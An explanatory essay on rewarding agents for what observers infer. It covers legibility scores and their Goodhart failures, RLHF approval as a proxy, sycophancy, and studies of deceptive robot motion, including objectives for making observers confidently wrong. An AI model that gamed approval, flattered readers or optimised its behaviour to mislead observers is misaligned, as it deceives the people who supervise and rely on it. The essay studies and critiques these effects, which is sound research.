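# Rewarding AI agents for what human observers infer: the risks of Goodhart effects and manipulation

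## What does it mean to reward an agent for what its observers infer?

An artificial agent is a robot or computer program that chooses actions. Its designers usually steer it with a reward, a number that planning or training is designed to maximize. The reward can depend on the state of the world (the table is clear, the parcel has arrived) or, partly or wholly, on what observers come to believe. Roboticists use belief-based rewards to make machines easier to understand. Developers of language models use something close to them when they train a chatbot on human ratings.

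An agent is rewarded for what its observers infer when its reward depends on a conclusion that a person draws from its behavior. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles side by side, while a person waits to take the other. If the hand moves in a straight line, the person may not know which bottle it is heading for until it has almost arrived. If the hand first swings out to the right, the person can guess much earlier that it is heading for the right-hand bottle. A designer could reward the arm for how soon the person guesses correctly. Similarly, a designer could reward a chatbot for the ratings readers give its answers. A reader rating an answer about a drug dose has no laboratory and perhaps little time, so the rating reflects how good the answer seems.

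The person at the table and the reader are both observers, people who watch an agent's behaviour or output and form beliefs about it. To plan around an observer, an agent needs an observer model, a formal account of how that person turns what they see into beliefs. The agent cannot observe those beliefs directly, so it has to rely on the model, whether the model is good or bad.

### Legibility and predictability

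Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguished two properties of motion that roboticists had often treated as one. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. For example, someone who sees beans going into a grinder infers that the goal is coffee, while someone who already knows the goal is coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder.

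When only one goal makes sense of a movement, a predictable movement is also legible, because the expected movement reveals the goal. With two bottles side by side, a movement can have one property without the other. The straight reach is predictable, but for most of its length an observer can't tell which bottle it is aimed at. The wide reach is legible, but it would look odd to anyone who knew the goal beforehand. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People write predictably in a diary, out of habit and with little effort, and legibly when someone else has to read the page.

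Roboticists still use this distinction. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) define both properties using a single model of human expectations. Predictability is the probability the model assigns to the robot's whole movement, given its goal. Legibility is the probability it assigns to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early moments. They propose estimating predictability from human demonstrations and corrections, and call these estimates proxies that researchers must check against what people report and do.

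Planning for legibility goes a step beyond measuring it. Dragan and Srinivasa describe this step, in the robot's voice, as "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". In their case the belief is true because the robot really is grasping the object, but the mathematics does not require the belief to be true.

### The observer-aware decision process

In 2021 Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, brought legibility, predictability and several related properties into one model, the observer-aware Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step in a world with some chance in it. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, an initial state ι,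 and a reward. The observer-aware version adds two items and changes the reward:

- Θ is the set of types, meaning the possible answers to whatever the observer is unsure of about the agent: its goal, its intention, its capability. For the arm, Θ contains "left bottle" and "right bottle".
- B is the assumed belief function. It takes the history of states and actions so far and returns b, a list with one probability for each type.
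- R(s, a, b) is the reward for taking action a in state s when the observer, by assumption, holds belief b.

The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ], where bₜ = B(hₜ)

and hₜ is the history up to step t. An ordinary reward would stop at R(s, a). With b in the formula, the same action in the same state can earn different amounts, depending on what the observer saw earlier.

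B can be any function from histories to beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein mostly use Bayes' rule, with an observer who expects the agent to act sensibly for whatever goal it has, so that better actions are exponentially more likely. In their maze example, the observer gives a first step south a probability of about 0.08 if the agent is heading for goal A and about 0.05 if it is heading for the other goal. An observer who starts at even odds and sees that step should then put 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05), or about 62 per cent, on A. This is why an agent whose reward grows with the observer's belief in A detours south.

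Different choices of R produce different behaviours in the same framework. If R grows as b approaches certainty about the true goal, the agent acts legibly. If R grows with belief in a false goal, the agent pretends to pursue that goal, which Miura and Zilberstein call simulation. If R grows with the observer's uncertainty, the agent hides its goal, which they call dissimulation. In that case the designer must also keep some reward for the task, since otherwise the agent can hide its goal by doing nothing. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also extends the legibility formalism to deceptive motion. The framework doesn't tie the observer's belief to the facts, so whether the agent is rewarded for accurate beliefs depends on the designer's choice of R.

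The belief b is also an assumed one. Miura and Zilberstein assume that the observer is passive, sees every state and action, and reasons in a way that the agent knows. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the framework to partial observability. A harder problem is that most models of goal inference assume the agent does not know anyone is watching. These models fail once the observer suspects that the agent is acting for their benefit. A person who sees the agent walk towards Y, and knows that it has reason to mislead, may well conclude that it wants X.

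### Three rewards that are easy to confuse

If τ is the agent's actual type, a reward for a true belief is R = b(τ), the probability that the observer assigns to that type. The agent is rewarded for the belief "left" when the arm is going left and for the belief "right" when it is going right. It can earn this reward only by informing the observer.

A reward for a particular belief is R = b(k), where the designer has fixed k in advance. If k happens to be true, this reward equals b(τ) and leads to the same behaviour, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching. The behaviour can differ when k is false. Miura and Zilberstein describe a robot that stacks blocks, one of them oddly shaped, before an observer who is unsure whether the robot can handle that block. Lifting it carries a penalty of 1 unit for a capable robot and 3 for an incapable one. A capable robot rewarded for the belief "capable"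 picks the block up and puts it down again, and the observer learns something true. If an incapable robot has the same reward, its best plan is to put on the same display whenever the belief is worth more than 3 units, which leaves the observer with a false belief.

Rewarding an agent for approval means rewarding it when a person judges its work favourably, such as by rating it highly, preferring it to another answer or giving it a thumbs-up. Approval depends partly on belief, since readers tend to approve of answers they think are correct. To that extent, rewarding approval works like rewarding the reader's belief that the work is good, whether or not it is. But approval also depends on tone, length, politeness and agreement with the reader's own views, so a reader can believe an answer and dislike it, or enjoy one she hasn't thought about. The best-known worry is that rewarding agreement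 leads to sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Of these rewards, only b(τ) is defined in terms of the facts, so a designer can compute it only where τ is known. The designer knows a robot's goal because they set it. When τ is the quality of a chatbot's answer, though, often nobody has measured it, so developers use approval, which they can collect.

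### How approval becomes a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes a way to train agents on tasks that people can recognise when done but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a simulated robot's backflip. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusted the agent to increase its predicted reward. For a language model, the clips become two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*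 (2025) gives the standard formula linking scores to choices as P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a probability of about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that r scores highly.

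Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF as now one stage of a longer training process. That process also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where the correctness of an answer can serve as the reward. Human preference is used mostly for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify. Lambert calls the RLHF reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want.

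RLHF uses a reward model as a proxy for human judgement, and human judgement as a proxy for quality. Training can exploit errors in either proxy. More comparisons from the same people help the reward model predict their judgements, but do not make those judgements more accurate. If the raters consistently mistake confidence for knowledge, a better reward model will predict that mistake more accurately.

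### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once somebody tries to use it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the Goodhart effect, which occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

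- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for high scores also selects for lucky noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, to take an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get tall players and miss some better ones.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage there.
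- Causal: someone acts on the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register has taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, responds to the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional variant is unavoidable wherever the proxy is inexact, but it can be mild. Suppose the score is the sum of the goal value and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. When the score is ten points above average, the goal value is then, on average, five points above its own average. The score overstates the gain, but higher scores still go with higher goal values on average.

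Optimising a proxy can weaken or even reverse its correlation with the goal. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", covers only the case where the measure becomes useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out when optimisation does harm. With bell-shaped errors, the Goodhart effect is weak. If extreme errors are common enough, with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the very highest scores, and further optimisation makes the outcome worse. For human ratings, the error is the gap between how good an answer looks and how good it is. How often that gap is extreme has to be measured, and it may change as the agent learns.

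*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of how the causal variant can arise in RLHF. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper describes the models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies and notes that its results might not carry over to more capable systems.

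Rewarding an agent for people's beliefs or approval most closely fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. A designer ties the agent's incentives to a measure, and the agent instead raises that measure through another cause, which the designer had overlooked or assumed to be constant. When the measure is a person's opinion of an answer, many other things can raise it, such as a confident tone, a tidy layout or the omission of an awkward fact. This can happen without hostile intent, because training reinforces whatever raised the score. Whether the result counts as deception or manipulation depends on how one defines those words.

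Suppose an agent can raise an observer's belief b that its work is good by the same amount in two ways. It can do better work, which takes effort c₁, or change only how the work looks, which takes effort c₂. Effort includes time, energy and, for a system in training, how hard the behaviour is to find by trial and error. If the reward depends on the work only through b, both methods receive the same reward, and the agent has an incentive to use the easier one. Sometimes the easier method is the honest one. For example, braking early may be the easiest way for a self-driving car to convince a pedestrian that it will stop, and then the reward produces the behaviour the designer hoped for. But if c₂ is smaller than c₁, the reward favours changing the observer's belief without improving the work.

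## Why can a robot become harder to read when its legibility score rises?

A robot maximises the belief that its observer model predicts, so where the model is wrong about people, a higher legibility score can go with a more confused observer. This can happen even though robot motion should be an easy case for rewarding beliefs, since the designer knows the robot's goal and can reward only the true belief about it. Roboticists met this problem as soon as they began to generate legible motion automatically.

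### The legibility score

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), start from a person who watches a robot move from a starting point S. At some moment the robot has reached a point Q, and the person wonders which of several goals it is heading for. The model assumes that people expect efficient movement. It measures efficiency with a cost C, where a cheaper movement is a more expected one. In their examples C is half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement, so the cheapest movement goes smoothly and straight to the goal. The probability that the observer gives to the true goal G_R is then

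P(G_R | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G_R) · exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_GR(Q)) / exp(−V_GR(S))

- ξ_S→Q is the part of the movement that the person has seen, and C[ξ_S→Q] is its cost.
- V_GR(Q) is the lowest possible cost of going on from Q to the true goal, and V_GR(S) is the lowest possible cost of reaching that goal from the start.
- P(G_R) is the probability the person gave to the goal before anything moved.
- Z is the sum of the same expression over all the candidate goals. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

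The fraction compares the route so far, plus the best way to finish it, with the best route from the start to a goal. The goal becomes less probable if the movement so far would be a detour on the way there.

The legibility score averages this probability over the movement:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G_R | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t and T is the total duration. The weight f(t) shrinks over time, so early certainty counts for more. With f(t) = T − t, the first half of the movement carries three quarters of the weight. The optimiser starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly bends the whole path in the direction that raises the score fastest. If the robot is reaching for the right-hand object, the path bulges to the right.

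### An observer who never suspects a fault

The cost of the movement so far, C[ξ_S→Q], does not depend on which goal the observer is considering. It appears in the expression for the true goal and in every term of Z, so it cancels. What remains is

P(G | Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

The model's probabilities therefore depend on where the robot is, not on how it got there. A hand that reached Q after three loops in the air produces the same probabilities as one that went directly, because the cancelled term was the only one that measured how odd the movement had been. Z covers only the listed goals, so their probabilities add up to 1 and "neither goal" has a probability of zero, however odd the movement becomes.

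With the squared-speed cost, V_G(Q) grows with the square of the distance from Q to the goal. Subtracting the value for one goal from the value for the other cancels the squared terms in Q, so the logarithm of the odds rises linearly as the robot moves sideways. Each equal step outwards multiplies the odds on the true goal by the same factor. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals, the score therefore still rises at every point of the path in the direction from the wrong goal towards the right one. It stops rising only at infinity, where the cost is also infinite. An optimiser left running keeps bending the path outwards for smaller and smaller gains.

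This runaway depends partly on the choice of cost. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still measures legibility with the same posterior and score, but uses path length as the cost. The distances from a point to two goals can never differ by more than the distance between the goals, so the odds have a ceiling. Once a robot reaches it, going further out doesn't raise its score. However, the cost of the movement so far still cancels out of the posterior, and the model still has no "neither goal" option.

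A small calculation, with illustrative numbers that do not come from the paper, shows how the model's judgment can differ from a person's. The true goal is at 1 on a line, the other goal is at −1, and the robot's sideways displacement is x. We assume that the plausibility of a position falls off with distance from each goal as exp(−(x − 1)²/2) and exp(−(x + 1)²/2). Multiplying out the squares shows that both expressions contain the factor exp(−x²/2), which represents how odd a wide movement is under either goal. This factor cancels when the model compares the goals, so the model weighs them in the ratio e^x to e^−x.

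A real observer might also consider that the robot is broken or busy with something else, in which case any position would seem about equally likely. This explanation lacks the factor that the two goals share, so its weight relative to theirs grows as e^(x²/2). If the observer starts with a slight suspicion of 0.1, the weight is 0.1 e^(x²/2).

| Displacement x | Model's probability of the true goal | Observer's probability of the true goal | Observer's probability of neither goal |
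|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The probability that the observer assigns to the true goal peaks at about 0.90, near x = 1.75. Up to that point, a higher score means the observer is better informed. Between x = 2 and x = 3, the model's probability rises by less than two percentage points while the observer's falls by twenty. This is an example of the extremal Goodhart effect.

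### The trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to restrict the optimiser to movements that an observer would still find fairly normal. They add the constraint C[ξ] ≤ β and call the permitted set of movements a trust region, because it is where they trust the model. The optimiser works as before until the cost reaches β. After that, it removes the part of each step that would raise the cost, so it can still reshape the path while the cost stays the same. Developers of language models do something similar when they penalise a model in training for drifting too far from the original model.

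The theory does not supply β, so the researchers tested different values on people. They made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two targets. One showed the most predictable path, labelled β = 0, and in the other six β doubled from 10 up to 320. Each participant watched one video, slowed down to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they felt sure of the target. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The researchers recruited 320 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed 297 responses after excluding incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention check.

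The size of the region clearly affected scores (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001). Every path with β of 20 or more scored higher than the predictable path, and the average was highest at 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had also expected scores to fall when β became very large, but the average did not fall significantly beyond 40, even at 320.

With a large β, people stopped the video near the beginning or near the end, but not in the middle. This pattern suggested that the middle of the movement might be confusing, but the measure could not show whether it was, because it recorded only when each viewer stopped the video.

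In a follow-up, 90 people saw the whole first half of the path for β = 0, 40 or 320. They then named the target, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and said how strongly they believed that the robot was going to neither target. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted against the path, differed between the three conditions (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = 0.03) and was highest at β = 40. For the pairwise comparison, the paper reports t(57) = 2.43 with p = 0.45, but these numbers are inconsistent and the p-value is probably a misprint. The "neither target" result is much stronger, with people believing this significantly more at β = 320 than at β = 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001).

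The case for an upper limit thus rests on the smaller study, and on one scene with a moving dot. The study tested only three values, so it shows that there is a problem by 320 but not where between 40 and 320 it begins. It establishes the mechanism fairly well, since people did consider the explanation that the model leaves out, and did so more when the movement was more extreme.

A trust region does not "fix the model itself", as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge. Inside the region, the robot still plans for an observer who never suspects a fault, and the limit stops it before the mistake gets large. The designer can't tell from the score whether the limit is too loose, so someone has to test it on people. A value of β found in one scene may not suit another, because when two targets are closer together, the robot has to exaggerate more to show which one is its goal.

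Any error in C also affects the region, because C measures its boundary. For a dot on a screen, a straight line to the target is a reasonable guess at what people expect. For an arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa admit that they do not know what makes a movement predictable, and they doubt that people expect the straightest movement of the joints, especially from a robot that doesn't look human. They suggest learning the cost from the observer's demonstrations or getting people used to how the robot moves.

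### Movements seen from the wrong place

A path can stay well inside the trust region and still fail, because the formula assumes that the observer sees the robot's exact position in space. A person sitting beside the robot sees something closer to a flat picture. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) gives the example of two bottles seen from the side. If the robot swings out to the right to show that it is going for the right-hand bottle, the person can barely perceive the swing. From the side, the right-hand bottle is further away and appears higher up, so the robot would be easier to read if it exaggerated its motion upwards.

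The method projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view, calculates the cost in that view, and then computes the score as before. In a test with 196 usable responses, the path tuned to the side view was significantly more legible to people watching from the side than the standard one (p = 0.040). However, the dot had to come down to its target near the end, and several participants wrote that it "appeared to be changing goals".

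In tests with a simulated seven-joint arm, viewers named the right goal 20 per cent of the time when the arm moved as the standard formula prescribes, and 44 per cent of the time when its movement was adapted to their viewpoint. Both movements were optimised to reveal the true goal. If viewers were choosing between two bottles, as in the earlier tests, guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. The standard movement would then have done worse than guessing, because its exaggeration pointed many viewers to the wrong bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that arm motion alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest adding head and torso movements.

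Obstacles in the line of sight have a similar effect. While something hides the robot, changing its path can't alter the observer's belief, so the optimiser sends it straight through the hidden stretch and exaggerates only where the person can see it. According to the model, the hidden part of the path doesn't affect the observer's belief once the robot reappears, because the goal-independent terms cancel here as well. In a study with 94 usable responses, people's success and confidence after the robot came back into view were nearly the same whichever of the two paths it had taken while hidden. The cancellation describes people reasonably well when the movement gives them no cause for alarm.

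Tuning a robot's movement to one person can make it harder for others to read. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), simulated a restaurant in which a robot waiter approaches one of two tables. Their score gives each point on the path a weight that is zero outside an observer's 120-degree field of view and rises towards its centre. They made one path for each of five seats at a table, and another with the older formula, which assumes the observer sees everything. Then 300 people each watched 60 videos from these seats and moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching.

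The tailored paths helped people with a poor view of the room, who were right about where the robot was going for a longer stretch before it arrived. People who could see most of the room gained little or nothing. When the robot was going to the upper table, a path made for one seat often worked less well for the others, but the follow-up tests found no such differences for the lower table. Results also differed between seats at the same angle from the intended viewer, because one had a better view of where the robot came from. A planner that serves several people at once would therefore have to know what each can see.

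On some tailored paths to the lower table, people lost confidence more often than on the standard path (for one seat, 0.81 times per video compared with 0.38). Many of these moments came just after a sharp turn. The model had given the true table a high probability throughout because the robot was always closer to it. But 158 participants said they had judged by the direction of movement, and only 63 mentioned distance to the tables. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people infer a walking or rolling robot's goal from its heading. If so, the model used the wrong evidence, and moving the robot closer to the correct table raised the score without making people more confident about its goal.

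A robot can also inform people about something they don't need to know. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people who meet a robot head-on in a hallway. The robot's direction of travel already makes its destination obvious, but the pedestrian needs to know which side it will pass on. In their first study, with 45 participants, people walked more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled the passing side than when it signalled the destination. Participants also rated the robot as more competent and less demanding to deal with. The effect was clearest when the robot kept updating its choice of side. The same formula produced both kinds of motion, using a different list of possible intentions for each.

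Their observer model also has a setting for inattention. As inattention rises, the modelled pedestrian becomes less certain of the robot's intention, until all intentions seem equally likely and the robot's motion conveys nothing. In a second study with 45 participants, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this benefit.

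### Learning the observer model from data

Researchers have mostly written observer models by intuition, but these models can also be learned from data. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) point out in *SLOT-V* that the usual way of testing legible motion already produces the right data. Researchers show people a movement and ask them to guess the goal, and the share of people who guess each goal can serve as a training label. SLOT-V trains a neural network to rate how strongly each position suggests each goal, adds up the ratings along the path, and turns the totals into probabilities.

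The labels in their experiments, however, came from four existing hand-written scores, including the legibility score of Dragan and colleagues, rather than from human guesses. The network learned to imitate these scores closely, even in scenes with new arrangements and numbers of goals. This shows that the method can represent the older models, but not whether it would predict people better than they do. The final step also divides the probability among the listed goals, so even a network trained on human guesses could not answer "neither goal" unless the researchers included that option.

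In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) train a generative model to produce movements at any requested level of legibility, from very clear to deliberately ambiguous. They evaluated the movements in simulation, using two computed scores and no human participants. One score adds up the squared distance between the robot and the wrong goal, with more weight on early moments. A robot could therefore keep raising its score by moving further from the wrong goal. Their model does not do this, because it learned from example paths within a bounded space, but nothing in the score itself prevents it. The evaluation shows that the robot's movements agree with a formula for legibility, and Shi and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

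### Robots that teach their objective by example

A robot may need to communicate more than its next destination. A passenger in a self-driving car would like to know how the car weighs speed against distance from other cars, so they can anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar traffic. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) represents the car's objective as a list of weights on features such as closeness to another car, acceleration and turning. To teach a viewer these weights, the car selects examples from 21,216 simulated highway situations. It picks those where, according to a model of the observer, seeing its best behaviour would most strengthen the viewer's belief in the true weights. The car drives in these situations as it would anyway, without exaggeration, and only the choice of situations is optimised for the audience.

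The simplest observer model assumes exact inference, meaning that the viewer rules out every set of weights under which the car's path would have been even slightly less than ideal. One example in a well-chosen situation is then enough, because every wrong set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path. After that example, the computed probability of the true weights reaches its maximum and the algorithm stops.

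Nobody watches cars with that precision, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of a less exact viewer. Each model compares the path the viewer sees with the path that other weights would have produced, and judges the match by reward, positions on the road, or general strategy. Depending on the model, a poor match either rules those weights out or only makes them less likely. In simulation, each modelled viewer learned best from the examples chosen for that viewer, but this is true by construction and isn't evidence about people.

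Huang and colleagues ran a study with 191 recruits, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After seeing the examples, participants considered six new situations and, for each, picked which of four paths fitted the car's style. Their confidence in each answer was added to their score if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong. Most of the less exact models did not do much better than exact inference. The best one, in which the viewer compares positions on the road and rules out poor matches, did significantly better (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues had picked it as the best of five before making that comparison, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence for it.

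They then compared the chosen examples with eight random ones, like those a passenger might happen to see. The best model's examples did not teach people significantly better than the random ones (p = 0.23). The single example from exact inference seemed to teach them less than the random ones did, even though the algorithm had calculated that it would teach the objective perfectly. The number of examples does not seem to explain this, since it was almost unrelated to performance across the conditions (r = 0.03).

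Viewers who had seen the car speed up and merge in front of another car, but had never seen it brake and merge behind one, tended to conclude that it always merges in front. On the strategy they hadn't seen, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The selection of examples left a false impression even though every example was genuine. Huang and colleagues then added a bonus for covering all the strategies. With this bonus, the best model's examples narrowly beat the random ones (p = 0.049), while random examples with full coverage did not (p = 0.159). These are small differences between small groups. The evidence about one-sided examples is stronger, though it is correlational. People's scores correlated at r = 0.83 with the number of helpful examples they had seen of a strategy, with one-sided teaching counted as negative.

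### Legible robots in shared tasks

Most of these studies asked people to watch and guess, but in practice people read a robot's motion so they can act on it, for instance by stopping the robot before it makes a mistake. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm onto a better course at any time. The robot moved legibly, predictably or illegibly, and was set to succeed in either 25 or 75 per cent of its 64 trials. One would expect legible motion to help people recognise mistakes early enough to correct them.

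Wang and colleagues found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections, and legibility did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. The robot's competence mattered more. People missed about 11 per cent of necessary corrections with the incompetent robot and 3 per cent with the competent one. They made unnecessary corrections in about 10 per cent of the competent robot's successful attempts and 2 per cent of the incompetent one's. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suspect that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard.

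Legibility did affect one thing, the link between how much physical effort people put into a correction and how precise it was. More effort usually went with somewhat more precision, but with the incompetent robot this link was significantly weaker when the motion was legible than when it was predictable (p = 0.0075). A learning algorithm that treats effort as a sign of precision would have less basis for doing so with the legible robot.

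Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The legible paths also came from optimising the score until it converged, which guarantees a high score but may not have helped participants infer the arm's goal any sooner.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer benefit, and a limit to it. In their system, a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps to reach it. The robot chooses directions that reveal its guess, but only from within a cone around the direct route, which limits exaggeration much as a trust region does. In a simulation with 20 participants, they set the weight on legibility to 0, 5 or 10. Halfway through the movement, people said that the robot had understood them in 38, 96 and 99 per cent of the trials, respectively.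 Their ratings of the collaboration, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 4.25, 7.00 and 6.95. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the highest setting and preferred the middle one. With a physical arm and 15 participants, legible help reduced the users' effort by 27 per cent, but the task took 12 per cent longer.

The robot's motion in this system reveals its belief about the user, which can be wrong. The design is partly meant to help users notice such errors sooner. But as the robot grows more confident and gets closer to the object, the user's share of control while steering drops from 60 per cent to as little as 20. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and mistaken, and they warn that clear, forceful help could then make the wrong guess harder for the user to ignore.

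## When does shaping an observer's beliefs become deception or manipulation?

A designer can turn a legible robot into a deceptive one by changing a single sign in its reward. Legible motion raises the probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the same observer model and had the robot lower that probability instead:

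minimise ∫ P(G_actual | ξ_S→ξ(t)) dt

G_actual is the goal the robot will reach. Since the robot must end up there, the observer eventually learns the truth, and the reward concerns only what the observer believes before the robot arrives.

### Deceptive motion

To find out how people would mislead an observer, Dragan and colleagues asked six volunteers to draw deceptive paths for a dot with two possible goals. In 67 per cent of cases the volunteers exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal, and many had the dot hover there before it darted to the right one. In 14 per cent they alternated between the goals, in 7 per cent they simply went to the wrong goal first, and in about 5 per cent they kept the dot between the two for as long as possible. The observer model can produce versions of the main strategies from different objectives:

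- Exaggerating: maximise ∫ P(G_decoy | ξ_S→ξ(t)) dt, where the decoy is a goal the robot does not have. With only two goals the probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as minimising the probability of the true goal.
- Switching: maximise ∫ P(σ(t) | ξ_S→ξ(t)) dt, where σ is a timetable of which goal to suggest when. In the example the suggestion changed after every quarter of the movement.
- Ambiguous: minimise ∫ |P(G_actual | ξ_S→ξ(t)) − P(G_other | ξ_S→ξ(t))| dt, which keeps the goals about equally likely.

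According to the model, exaggeration should work best because it makes the observer "confidently wrong" rather than just unsure. In a study with 313 usable responses, viewers saw part of a path and guessed the goal. As predicted, exaggeration misled them most often, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were certain that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, although it was moving straight up the middle. A planner that aims only for uncertainty can therefore still leave people with false beliefs.

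In another test, 120 people watched a real robot arm, and the deceptive movement misled them far more often than the direct one. Their comments suggest that they reasoned much as the observer model assumes. Some said that swinging left first would have been an inefficient way to reach the bottle on the right. When the arm then turned towards that bottle, some still thought it would grasp the left one, for instance because they took the turn as an adjustment of its angle.

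The optimiser in these studies improves a path through small local changes, so it can miss better deceptions, especially around obstacles. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) searched for the best deceptive strategy overall. In a grid with obstacles, their paths led viewers to guess wrong about twice as often as paths from the older method, and about ten times as often as the shortest path.

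Their observer model also includes a number, α, for how much inefficiency the observer expects. If α is small, a slight detour is enough to mislead, because the observer expects a robot heading for the true goal to take one of the shortest routes. As α grows, the robot has to go closer to the decoy to mislead the observer. In their example, once α reaches 20, the robot stops trying to mislead and takes the shortest path. Legible and deceptive robots both depend on people assuming that an action has a sensible purpose, so a robot's movement can neither inform nor mislead an observer who draws no conclusions from it.

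Deception also takes time. In a simulated drive through Manhattan, Savas and colleagues required the agent to have at least an 80 per cent chance of reaching its goal within a time limit. It drove straight there when the limit was 30 minutes, but when the limit was 40 minutes it first drove as if heading for the decoy.

### Trust and repetition

In a study by Dragan and colleagues, twelve people played a game against the robot arm. They had to guess which of two bottles it would grab and take that bottle first. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, people rated the robot a better opponent (p < 0.001) and less trustworthy (p < 0.01).

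Only seven of the twelve participants thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm, which "had to stretch". One person who thought the deception was intentional trusted the robot no less, because it had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less even though it had played fairly, because they now knew it could trick them. The study had no comparison group that played the third round against an honest robot, so part of the drop in trust may have come from losing.

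The best strategy for one round was a poor one over many rounds. If a robot with two possible goals always points to the wrong one, an observer who notices can choose the other. Suppose the robot misleads with probability q and is legible the rest of the time. An observer who knows q can then be right with probability max(q, 1 − q). This probability is 100 per cent if the robot always or never misleads. It falls to a minimum of 50 per cent when q is one half, because then even the robot's honest movements give the observer no information about its goal.

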